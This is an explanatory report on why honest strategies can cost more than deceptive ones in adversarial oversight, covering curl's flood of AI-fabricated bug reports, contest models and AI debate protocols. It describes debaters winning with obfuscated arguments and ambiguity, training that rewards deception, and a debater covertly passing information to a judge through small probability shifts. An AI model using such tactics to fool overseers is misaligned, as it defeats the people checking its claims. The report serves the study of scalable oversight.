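# When honest strategies cost more than dishonest ones in adversarial oversight

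## What it means for honesty to cost more than deception

Adversarial oversight is a way to settle questions that are too hard for a judge to settle alone. The judge is the limited person, model or program that decides the outcome. Parties with opposed interests argue, look for faults or bet against one another, and the judge relies on each party's incentive to win to reveal what another would hide. Trial courts are an old example. AI debate is a proposal for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes it as a method in which competing agents help a verifier with few resources assess claims that it cannot reliably evaluate alone. Bug bounties, prediction markets and audits use versions of the same idea.

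Such a contest can go wrong even when anyone with enough patience could check the truth, because the side defending the truth may have to do far more work than its opponent. Stenberg (2024), the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, describes an example in *Daniel's week, December 13, 2024*. In December 2024, someone asked ChatGPT what the major bug in a piece of code was, got a plausible but false answer, and then asked for a bug report that would make the problem sound extremely major. The user filed at least twelve reports against widely used projects, including curl. The maintainers know about the prompts because the user accidentally pasted the conversation into some of the reports.

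Writing two prompts takes perhaps a minute. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on his site daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg estimated that each report to curl's security team occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. That is between 1.5 and 12 hours of expert time, or 90 to 720 times as long as the prompts took. The crudest fakes can be dealt with faster, and GitHub deleted the December user and all the reports within four hours. One fabricated report that Stenberg dissects in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugger session, register contents and crash. A maintainer has to look for the function and try to reproduce the crash before concluding that they are made up.

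### Winning in principle and winning at a price

In this report, the honest side is the party arguing for, checking or reporting what is true, and the dishonest side is the party trying to get something false accepted. A party can be on the dishonest side without meaning to deceive. Stenberg thinks many of the people who sent curl nonsense reports sincerely believed they were helping. The curl maintainers have to be both the judge and the honest side, because nobody else has a reason to argue against the reporter. In a debate or a lawsuit, a separate party makes the opposing argument.

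Theorists want such a procedure to be complete, which guarantees that an honest party with a true claim can win, and sound, which guarantees that a false claim loses when an honest opponent plays well. For one debate protocol, Holland and colleagues restate completeness as the requirement that for every true claim there exists a strategy that wins with probability at least two thirds, whatever the opponent does. That strategy may take more work than the honest party can do, so a protocol needs a separate bound on the work its participants must do. Soundness has the same gap, because a false claim can win if the honest opponent can't do the work that playing well requires.

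The cost ratio measures the gap. It is what the honest side must spend to prevail, divided by what the dishonest side spends. A ratio of 1 means that truth and falsehood are equally expensive to defend, and the curl figures put it in the hundreds. Parties pay in different currencies:

- **Compute.** A debating model may need an enormous search to locate the error in an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know to be flawed somewhere though neither can afford to find where.
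- **Capital.** This includes money that a party only locks up or puts at risk, such as a bond, a deposit that the party forfeits if its claim or challenge turns out false. An honest challenger who gets every deposit back still had to have the money.
- **Checking effort.** This is mostly expert hours, and nobody can buy more of them at short notice. Some of Stenberg's colleagues may have three hours a week for curl in total.

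A high ratio does harm in more than one way. The most obvious is exhaustion, where the honest side runs out of resources and loses by default. The computer scientist Donald Knuth welcomed reports of errors in his books for over fifty years, and he insists on verifying each one himself. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at any report submitted after 25 November until he had posted updated lists of known errors, because readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could read them. Most of the reports were repeats rather than lies, but a true report of a new error now has to wait with the rest.

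The honest side can be exhausted only if it takes part, and it may decline to because it gains too little from winning. This is the general form of the verifier's dilemma, in which a self-interested checker stops checking when cheating is rare and checking takes resources. Overload can also deprive people of pay for honest work. Google paused monetary rewards for open-source bugs when its staff could not keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026), and capable bug hunters lost that income too.

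Training adds a harm that can occur even when no party is exhausted or absent. If developers reward a model for winning debates, and dishonest play wins more often for the same compute, training strengthens the deception that debate is meant to catch. Cash rewards had a comparable effect on people reporting bugs to curl. The project closed its bounty at the end of January 2026, explaining in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* that rewards give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

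### A simple contest

Economists model lawsuits, lobbying and advertising as contests in which each side spends to improve its chance of winning. The simplest such model gives a usable first answer to how much a given cost gap hurts the honest side.

Let the honest side put in x units of effort and the dishonest side y, and let the honest side win with probability x/(x + y). A unit of effort costs the honest side h and the dishonest side d. Winning is worth V to either of them. The honest side then picks x to maximise V·x/(x + y) − h·x, and the dishonest side does the corresponding sum for y. Each keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

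V·y/(x + y)² = h  and  V·x/(x + y)² = d

Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = d/h. The honest side therefore wins with probability d/(h + d). If its effort costs four times as much as the dishonest side's, it wins one time in five.

The two sides spend the same amount of money, since h·x = d·y. When honesty costs four times as much as deception, each side spends 16% of the stake V. Their budgets make them look equally committed, but the honest side's money buys only a quarter as much effort. After paying for its effort, the honest side expects to keep 4% of V and the dishonest side 64%. Any fixed cost of entry above 4% of V therefore keeps the honest side out of the contest, which is the participation harm again. Katz makes the same point about courts in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, where overhead costs mean that many small grievances never become cases.

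The definition of the cost ratio must also specify what probability of winning counts as "prevail". Against a fixed level of dishonest effort, the honest side must spend four times as much as its opponent to have even odds. To have a 90% chance of winning, it needs nine times its opponent's effort, and each unit of effort costs it four times as much, so the ratio is 36.

Only the ratio of stakes to costs matters in Katz's model. *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* (Osório and Luppi, 2019) likewise treats a rise in costs as equivalent to a fall in stakes. A volunteer whose effort costs the same as the attacker's, but who has a quarter as much to gain, also wins one time in five.

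Katz models a judge who weighs the arguments on each side, plus some random noise. If research has diminishing returns (the number of arguments grows with the logarithm of spending) and the noise follows a logistic curve, each side's chance of winning is exactly its share of total effort, x/(x + y). Other models of the judge give other formulas. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) considers a court that rules for one side whenever the evidence passes a fixed threshold. If both parties know the court's initial leaning, the weightier evidence wins with certainty, and the contest becomes what economists call an all-pay auction. Removing the noise from the verdict in this way does not help the honest side if the judge still measures only effort. When honesty costs four times as much as deception and the court leans neither way, the standard solution of the auction has the honest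 side staying out three times in four, winning one time in eight, and gaining nothing on average.

### A judge who partly sees the merits

Real judges are not that blind. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a function in which success depends on the true degree of fault as well as on effort. In the form that Osório and Luppi give for it, with the honest side as plaintiff, the probability of winning is

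F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α)

F, between 0 and 1, is how far the judge thinks the merits favour the honest side, and α is how strongly effort affects the result. The same derivation shows that the two sides still spend equal amounts and that the honest side's odds of winning are F/(1 − F) multiplied by (d/h)^α.

When both sides have equal costs, the honest side wins with probability F, so its chance of winning matches the merits of its case. If the honest side's costs are four times higher and α = 1, F has to reach 0.8 before it gets even odds, and at F = 0.95 it wins 83% of the time. Katz notes that in a middle range of F, the merits favour a party who is still more likely to lose. At F = 0.75, for example, the honest side wins only 43% of the time. The table shows how quickly the honest side's chances fall as the cost gap widens, with α = 1 throughout.

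| Unit costs, honest to dishonest | Chance of winning, merits invisible | Share of the stake kept after costs | F needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 11% | 0.67 |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 0.8% | 0.91 |

Lowering α also helps. When honesty costs four times as much as deception and F = 0.8, reducing α to 1/2 raises the honest side's chance of winning from a half to two thirds. As α approaches zero, the cost gap stops mattering. Hirshleifer and Osborne also found that achieving a just outcome at low cost depends on how decisive effort is relative to true fault.

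Osório and Luppi object that enough effort always wins in this kind of function, whereas even unlimited argument may not win in a courtroom. In their alternative, part of every argument is unsound, and the opponent can use that part. Suppose 90% of the honest side's argument is sound, compared with 60% of the dishonest side's. If the dishonest side puts in four times as much effort, the honest side now wins half the time, because 40% of what its opponent produces works in its favour. This is encouraging when the flaws in a false argument are easy to find. It helps much less against an obfuscated argument, whose flaw would take more effort to find than anyone can put in.

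We also can't assume that F favours the truth. Skaperdas and Vaidya think it natural that the truthful side should get better evidence for the same spending, but they acknowledge exceptions, such as people made ill by asbestos, who have trouble proving that asbestos was the cause.

### Rules that change the costs

The contest model's biggest omission is that it treats h and d as fixed, when in practice the rules of the procedure set much of both. Protocol designers work mainly on those rules, and the curl project has considered or tried several changes to them. A submission fee, refundable for proper reports, would make false reports more expensive, but Stenberg found the idea hostile for an open project and had no system for handling the money. HackerOne, the platform that took curl's reports, lowers a user's reputation after a bad report, but this does little when a new account is free.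 Free accounts also allow a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants. Since 26 October 2026, curl has required reporters to file minor vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, presents this change as a matter of survival for overloaded maintainers. Public filing lets outsiders help assess reports, so h falls for the core team even if the total work stays the same.

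Debate rules can affect how often the listener is wrong even when nobody's costs change. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a question with five aspects, each equally likely to favour either debater. The right answer is the one most aspects support. Both debaters know all five aspects, the listener knows none, and each debater may prove just one. Under a simple rule, where the second speaker wins by rebutting with the next aspect on the list (or automatically, if the first speaker cites the last one), the listener reaches the wrong answer in 5 of the 32 possible cases. The best possible rule cuts that to 3. The remaining mistakes are due to limited attention, since the listener would never err if one debater could present three aspects.

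Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that a debater cannot lie, because every argument requires hard evidence. Where that is true or nearly true, the cost ratio falls below 1, meaning that deception costs more than honesty. If the contest is reversed so that dishonest effort is four times as costly, the honest side wins four times in five. Mathematics has moved in this direction. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof by machine, so passing off an invalid derivation is very hard and checking a valid one takes almost no effort. People must still judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs ran to 20.6 megabytes and the statements needing human audit to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. However,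 those statements contained 218 purpose-built definitions, and four weeks later one result was still in dispute over whether its formal version matched the claim.

Something similar has happened at curl, where fabricated reports have been practically gone since spring 2026, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*. Reports now often come with a working demonstration of the problem, which is hard to fake for a crash that does not happen. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities with code to reproduce them. The maintainers judged that 41 pointed to real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Three others were not bugs, and the last had the issue backwards, so its recommended fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

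## Debate: false arguments that are cheap to make and costly to refute

AI debate is meant for questions that can't be settled by a direct test, the way a maintainer can settle a bug report by running the code. The judge can check only small pieces of the case for an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for these questions. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the model to win, and after training they can ask it for an answer without running a debate.

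Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would cover weather, beaches, prices and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument. The judge has to understand only the last point and can trust the rest, assuming a strong opponent would have attacked any weaker point.

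### How a short debate can settle a long argument

In recursive debate, one side makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims that together settle it. The opponent picks the subclaim it thinks is false, and that subclaim becomes the new topic. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Alice states how many primes are below some large number, and how many lie in each half of the range. The judge checks only that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on, until the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds.

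"AI safety via debate" proves that, with optimal play, debate lets a judge that runs in polynomial time correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Running in polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without an opponent, a judge who checks proposed answers reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

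The proof places no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Bob can always count the primes and point to the false half. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. For real debaters, they relied on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which amounts to a cost ratio below 1. They considered it an empirical question whether the conjecture holds in any particular setting.

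Their evidence came from a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, revealing a total of six pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. This supports the conjecture for cases where the honest side can see the truth and only has to convey it. The experiment did not test cases where the honest side would need a huge computation to find the flaw in its opponent's case.

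How much harder lying has to be depends on the scoring. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a critique from December 2020, considers a game in which a debater gains one point for a convincing refutation and loses two if the opponent then refutes that refutation. In that game, exposing a lie is worthwhile only if the exposure is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. A general argument for honesty would need this to hold even for the easiest lie and the hardest truthful refutation, since a dishonest debater can choose what to lie about.

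### Debates between people

Irving and Christiano went on to test debate on people with Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their work in the second half of 2019. People who knew physics stood in for the models, and people who knew much less acted as judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage rather than a slight statistical edge.

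Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation. The team therefore imposed a recursive structure. In each round, each debater made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to the other's argument. One disputed objection then became the topic of the next round.

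Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the opponent questioned the increase, but the ice and the air together when the opponent questioned the spill. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so the human players approximated this by going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side.

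One tactic still worked after all the changes to the rules. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often create an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes had encountered an early case while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes was confident that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not identify the faulty step.

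Barnes and Christiano later built larger arguments of this kind on purpose. As far as they could tell, they could do so for every physics question they had been studying. Whichever side is honest, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says probably contains no serious error. The other debater says it probably does but can't say where. Checking individual steps rarely settles the matter, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct. Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 final steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 at random finds no error 98% of the time. If the judge initially considered an honest argument and an obfuscated one equally likely, 20 checks without an error raise the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to 50.5%.

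The evidence that people can reliably produce obfuscated arguments is informal. Barnes told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written and reviewed some obfuscated arguments and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice.

### The primality example

The clearest illustration is that we can show a number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors. If n is an odd prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 91, 2^90 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to factor the product of two large random primes, and the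 security of RSA encryption depends on that.

Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, as their example. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a version with any number of intervals. Let N be a number of this kind and p its smaller prime factor, which can't exceed √N. The debate goes as follows:

1. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that this is false.
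2. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to √N into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. This is a valid decomposition, because N would be prime if all q claims were true.
3. Exactly one claim is false, the one about the interval that contains p. The honest debater has to challenge one interval and doesn't know which to choose.
4. The dishonest debater divides the chosen interval into q smaller ones and repeats the claim for each. Once the honest debater has chosen wrongly, every later claim is true.
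5. After d rounds, a single number is left, and the judge divides N by it. Unless that number is p, there is a remainder and the dishonest side wins.

An honest debater who could always choose the right interval would find p, so any reliable way for the honest debater to win is also a way to factor N. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know p.

The work needed to find the false claim grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The dishonest side writes q claims in each of d rounds, or q × d in total, but the full tree of possible claims has q at the first level, q² at the second and q^d at the last. An honest debater who knows only that one of these final claims is false may have to check all q^d of them, and will check about half on average. If the debater instead picks a claim at random in each round, the probability of reaching the false one is 1/q^d.

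With q = 10 and d = 6, the dishonest side writes 60 claims and the honest side faces a million. If checking a claim takes as much work as writing one, the honest side does nearly 17,000 times as much work in the worst case. For RSA-2048, splitting into tenths would take about 300 rounds, and the last level would have more than 10^300 claims. Factoring algorithms are much faster than trying every number, but still too slow to make the honest side's task feasible.

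Brown-Cohen and colleagues define decomposition generally enough that a tree of width q and depth d can have an underlying proof of up to q^d pieces. They note that in the original form of recursive debate, either false claims can win or someone has to expand the whole tree, which is the work debate was supposed to avoid.

### Hiding an error without number theory

Barnes and Christiano also give a method that needs only elementary logic. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which.

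If the opponent challenges A, the debater picks another statement, B, that has even odds of being true, and claims both that B implies A and that "B implies A" implies A. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on B. A similar move defends the claim that A implies F. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible final claims, only one of which is false. In a physics debate, the debater would do the equivalent by choosing a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes has since said that, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured, this method may not work for arbitrary claims.

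Counting problems like the one in the 2018 proposal are also vulnerable. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who know the correct total but can count exactly only within small intervals and must estimate the count in larger ones. Suppose the dishonest debater adds 8 to the total and spreads the excess evenly. The excess in each half is too small to distinguish from estimation error, and it halves every round. If the intervals become small enough to count after 20 rounds, there are about a million of them, and roughly eight contain an error. An honest debater who has to guess at each split reaches an interval with an error in about 1 of every 131,000 debates.

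### Attempts to expose the trick

The honest debater can reply that the opponent's argument is suspicious as a whole. This probably works for RSA-2048, and Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater can offer a proof that the primality test is correct. The dishonest debater can say that the proof has an error somewhere, but finding an error in a short proof is far easier than factoring N, so if they can't find one, there probably isn't one.

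In physics, the honest side may have nothing as persuasive to offer. An expert who has solved many problems may feel that an argument about forces is needlessly messy and that one about energy would be cleaner. Barnes told Filan that a bad argument in mechanics might look "a bit fishy" for this reason, but that Barnes would have no idea what reasonable arguments look like in quantum physics. A lay judge has that problem with every question. The honest debater could try to justify the intuition by claiming that it worked on both the first and second halves of the debater's training examples, and inviting a challenge to either claim. But a debater is unlikely to remember how well the intuition did on each example, so this becomes another search that neither side can feasibly complete. A dishonest debater can also call an honest argument suspicious, and the judge has no independent way to decide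 who is right.

Another option is to distrust any long argument that a single error could overturn. This stops obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments are often also long and vulnerable to a single error. An expert who reaches an answer through shortcuts has to replace each one with steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest arguments as trees, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side on it.

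Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless it has many flaws. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 10% of the steps are false, 20 random checks will find an error at least 88% of the time when the conclusion is wrong. If an argument has one fatal error in 1,000 steps, 20 random checks will find it 2% of the time. They believe that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough.

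Limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems whose answers a judge can trust from PSPACE to MA. Problems in MA have proofs short enough to write out in full, which a checker can verify quickly with the help of random choices. Barnes and Christiano point out that, with enough compute to check every step, the debaters can write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human can look for flaws. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, has the debaters write out the full argument, despite the extra work, so that an efficient honest debater can always win.

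Cross-examination also fails, because an obfuscated argument need not contain an inconsistency for questioning to expose. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs, but that result again assumes unlimited debaters. It works against ambiguity because the dishonest debater needs a word to mean two incompatible things, and a saved copy of that debater has to choose one. In the primality example, every copy of the dishonest debater will say that the interval in question has no factor, just as the original did. Questioning can reveal only what the opponent knows, and the opponent doesn't know where p is. The same limit applies to letting the debaters read each other's internal activations, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 and expected to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to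 refute".

Another of the team's rules may even favour the dishonest side. To stop dishonest debaters from stalling, it deducts a small part of a debater's score each time they choose the next subclaim. An honest debater normally recovers these points by reaching the flaw, but against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater loses points round after round and almost never reaches it.

### A soundness problem or a completeness problem

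Researchers disagree about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem of soundness or completeness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest strategy that takes little compute but forces the honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win. This is a failure of soundness for debaters with limited compute, since a false claim survives. Barnes has always thought of it as a completeness problem. On this view, a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but some true claims then lose because the honest arguments for them look the same as obfuscated ones.

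Each description fits a different rule for arguments that nobody has managed to refute. In the 2018 version, the judge accepts claims about large computations until someone disproves them, so obfuscated falsehoods win. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also questions this rule. If the judge instead rejects fragile arguments by default, true but fragile arguments lose. Declaring a draw doesn't solve the problem, because dishonest debaters could then force draws. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about this as much as about dishonest debaters winning, since a method that always ends in a draw is unusable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject fragile arguments in their protocol, prover-estimator debate, on the grounds that it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

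How obfuscation is described affects what counts as progress. For anyone who saw it as a threat to soundness, a protocol that reliably rejects false arguments is a large step. Barnes was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it solved the examples from 2020 or should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The severity of the problem then depends largely on how often a true claim has a compact or robust argument that an honest debater can find. Barnes thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in the human tests missed some of these arguments, and could have made their cases more robust by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

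## Debate protocols in which an efficient honest debater can win

Obfuscated arguments work because nobody writes them out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by restricting debate to arguments that both debaters can write out and check in full. An honest debater can then win in polynomial time, however much computation the opponent uses, and the judge still checks only one step.

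### The formal guarantee

The definition describes a debate protocol by three quantities: the time an honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions, q, that the judge puts to people. Debater A argues that the answer to a problem is yes, and debater B argues that it is no. Completeness and soundness become conditions on probabilities, for some fixed c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

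- **Completeness.** If the correct answer is yes, an honest A gets the judge to answer yes with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- **Soundness.** If the correct answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability of a yes to at most s, whatever A does.

The time limit applies only to the honest strategies. A dishonest debater may use unlimited computing time and must still lose more often than it wins. The protocol is doubly efficient if honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge runs in much less. The judge's time may grow at most linearly with the length of the problem and of a single question, and q should grow more slowly than the length of the problem or, ideally, stay constant.

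The questions go to a human-judgment oracle, which formally represents asking a person one small yes-or-no question. In a code review, the question might be whether a line does what the specification requires, given the lines it depends on. Debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would answer, and they can lie about their predictions. The judge consults it by asking real people, and only the judge's questions count as human effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can predict people's answers very accurately, but acknowledge that this may be too generous.

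### One disputed step

The protocol is simplest when everyone would answer each question the same way. Suppose a model proposes a change of 10,000 lines of code. The review consists of querying the oracle about each line and approving the change only if every line passes.

1. A writes out the whole review, with an answer for every line.
2. B names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the ones it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. B wins if the step is wrong, and A wins if it is right.

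If A approves faulty code, at least one step in the written review must be wrong, and B can find it by doing the review itself. If A's review is correct, any step B names will pass the judge's check. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the judge would still ask only one question, even for a million lines.

This limits the honest side's work relative to the work of solving the problem, but not relative to the opponent's work. When A is the dishonest debater, the two sides do about the same amount of work, because A must write T steps and B must check them. When B is dishonest, it can name a step at random with almost no work, while A has to write out the entire review. A still wins, so this imbalance does no harm as long as A has enough compute for T steps.

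### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on caffeine and learning that excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. If three quarters of people would see a flaw in some study, they treat the oracle's answer as a random draw that comes up yes 75% of the time. Each step of the computation then becomes a round of debate:

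1. A states the probability of a yes at this step, given the answers so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. A records a yes if the result is no higher than the stated probability, and a no otherwise.
4. B either accepts the round or stops the debate.

The result in step 2 is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as at least one debater chose its number at random, so neither can steer the recorded answer. This step uses cross-examination, in which each number comes from a separate copy of a debater that can't see the other number. If B stops the debate at a question, the judge puts only that question to many people and compares the share who say yes with A's stated probability. A loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, where d is a constant that sets the precision. If B never stops the debate,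 the last recorded answer decides the outcome.

With this protocol, the honest debater has at least a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance, but getting from 60% to 99% takes about 130 debates. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a computer-checked proof in Lean that the protocol is correct.

### The Lipschitz condition

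Debaters can only estimate probabilities, and small errors can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every oracle probability shifts by at most δ, the probability that the computation outputs yes shifts by less than K·δ.

In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) contrast averaging people's answers with taking their XOR, which shows whether the number of yeses is odd. Averaging by picking one of 1,000 people at random and reporting that person's answer has a K of about 1. For the XOR, suppose all 1,000 people are certain to say no. The number of yeses is then zero, which is even. If each person instead has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the number is odd 43% of the time.

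Code review behaves more like the second case. If a review approves a change only when all 1,000 lines pass, and each line is certain to pass, approval is certain. Lowering each line's chance of passing to 99.9% cuts the chance of approval to 37%, so K is at least 600. Any computation in which every step must be right has this problem once people's answers are uncertain.

### How large a constant can be

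The judge's questions number O(K²). This is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on T, the length of the computation. The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge draw 192·d²·log 100 samples. The base of the logarithm is not stated, but the proof gets its error bound of 1/50 from the expression 2e^(−log 100), which equals 1/50 only if the logarithm is natural. For K = 1, the number of samples is

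192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

When B stops a debate, the judge needs about 20 million answers to a single question. At a minute each, that is 166 years of full-time work. Carrying out the computation directly would take at most T questions, so with these constants the debate saves human effort only when the computation has more than 20 million steps. At K = 10, the judge needs 2 billion answers.

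Some of this number comes from loose bounds in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, gives the same reliability with a sixth of the samples. The final probabilities also allow d to be 50K instead of 150K, which divides the number by a further nine. Together these changes reduce it to about 370,000 for K = 1. The Lean proof uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt.

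Even with tighter constants, the protocol is impractical for the code review. Suppose 25 reviewers vote on each of the 1,000 lines, and nine in ten people would agree about any given line. Majority voting reduces K to about 6.5. The judge would still need 840 million samples with the published constants, or 16 million with the tighter ones, while the whole review takes only 25,000 judgments. When people agree this strongly, it would make more sense to treat the majority's answer as certain and use the simpler protocol, in which the judge has to settle only one line.

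Uncertainty also increases the computation honest debaters need. In the strategy used in the published proof, they estimate the probability at every step from 192·d²·log(100T) simulated answers. For K = 1 and 10,000 steps, that is about 60 million simulations per step. A dishonest A can write down a probability without simulating anything. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly would avoid most of this computation.

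Because the judge tolerates small errors, A has some freedom even when its answer is correct. Holland and colleagues show that A can adjust its probabilities slightly to give the judge information about an unrelated matter, with little effect on its chance of winning. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for errors that persist across rounds, which adds to the judge's work.

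### The price of writing everything out

Even when the answers are certain, the debaters have to write and check every step in a form that people can judge. Suppose the proposed change contains 10,000 functions, and two of them are dangerous together. A model might recognise the problem immediately from experience, but a person might need to consider about 50 million pairs of functions. The judge still answers one question, but A has to write out 50 million steps and B has to check them.

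*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on the protocol, argues that there is a limit to how much longer the human version of an argument can be than the AI's. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and under the extended Church–Turing thesis any computation can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can mean squaring the number of steps, which can make a long argument far too long to write out.

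The obvious remedy is recursive debate, in which A starts with a short argument in its own terms and expands only the step that B disputes. If each of 10,000 steps expands into 10,000 more, A writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. However, A can include steps that neither debater can evaluate, which brings back obfuscated arguments.

The same post discusses letting B expose such bluffs. In the primality example, B can multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of A about the product. B knows the answer, so it can catch A making false claims about such problems. This requires B to create problems that look just like the real ones but have hidden solutions, and the post describes cryptographic puzzles for which that is infeasible. A can also reply that it doesn't know the answer to B's problem. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers says that they don't know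 how to make this protocol work.

### How little the judge can read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the problem and the debate that a judge must read. It proves that a constant multiple of log n bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, where n is the length of the problem in bits.

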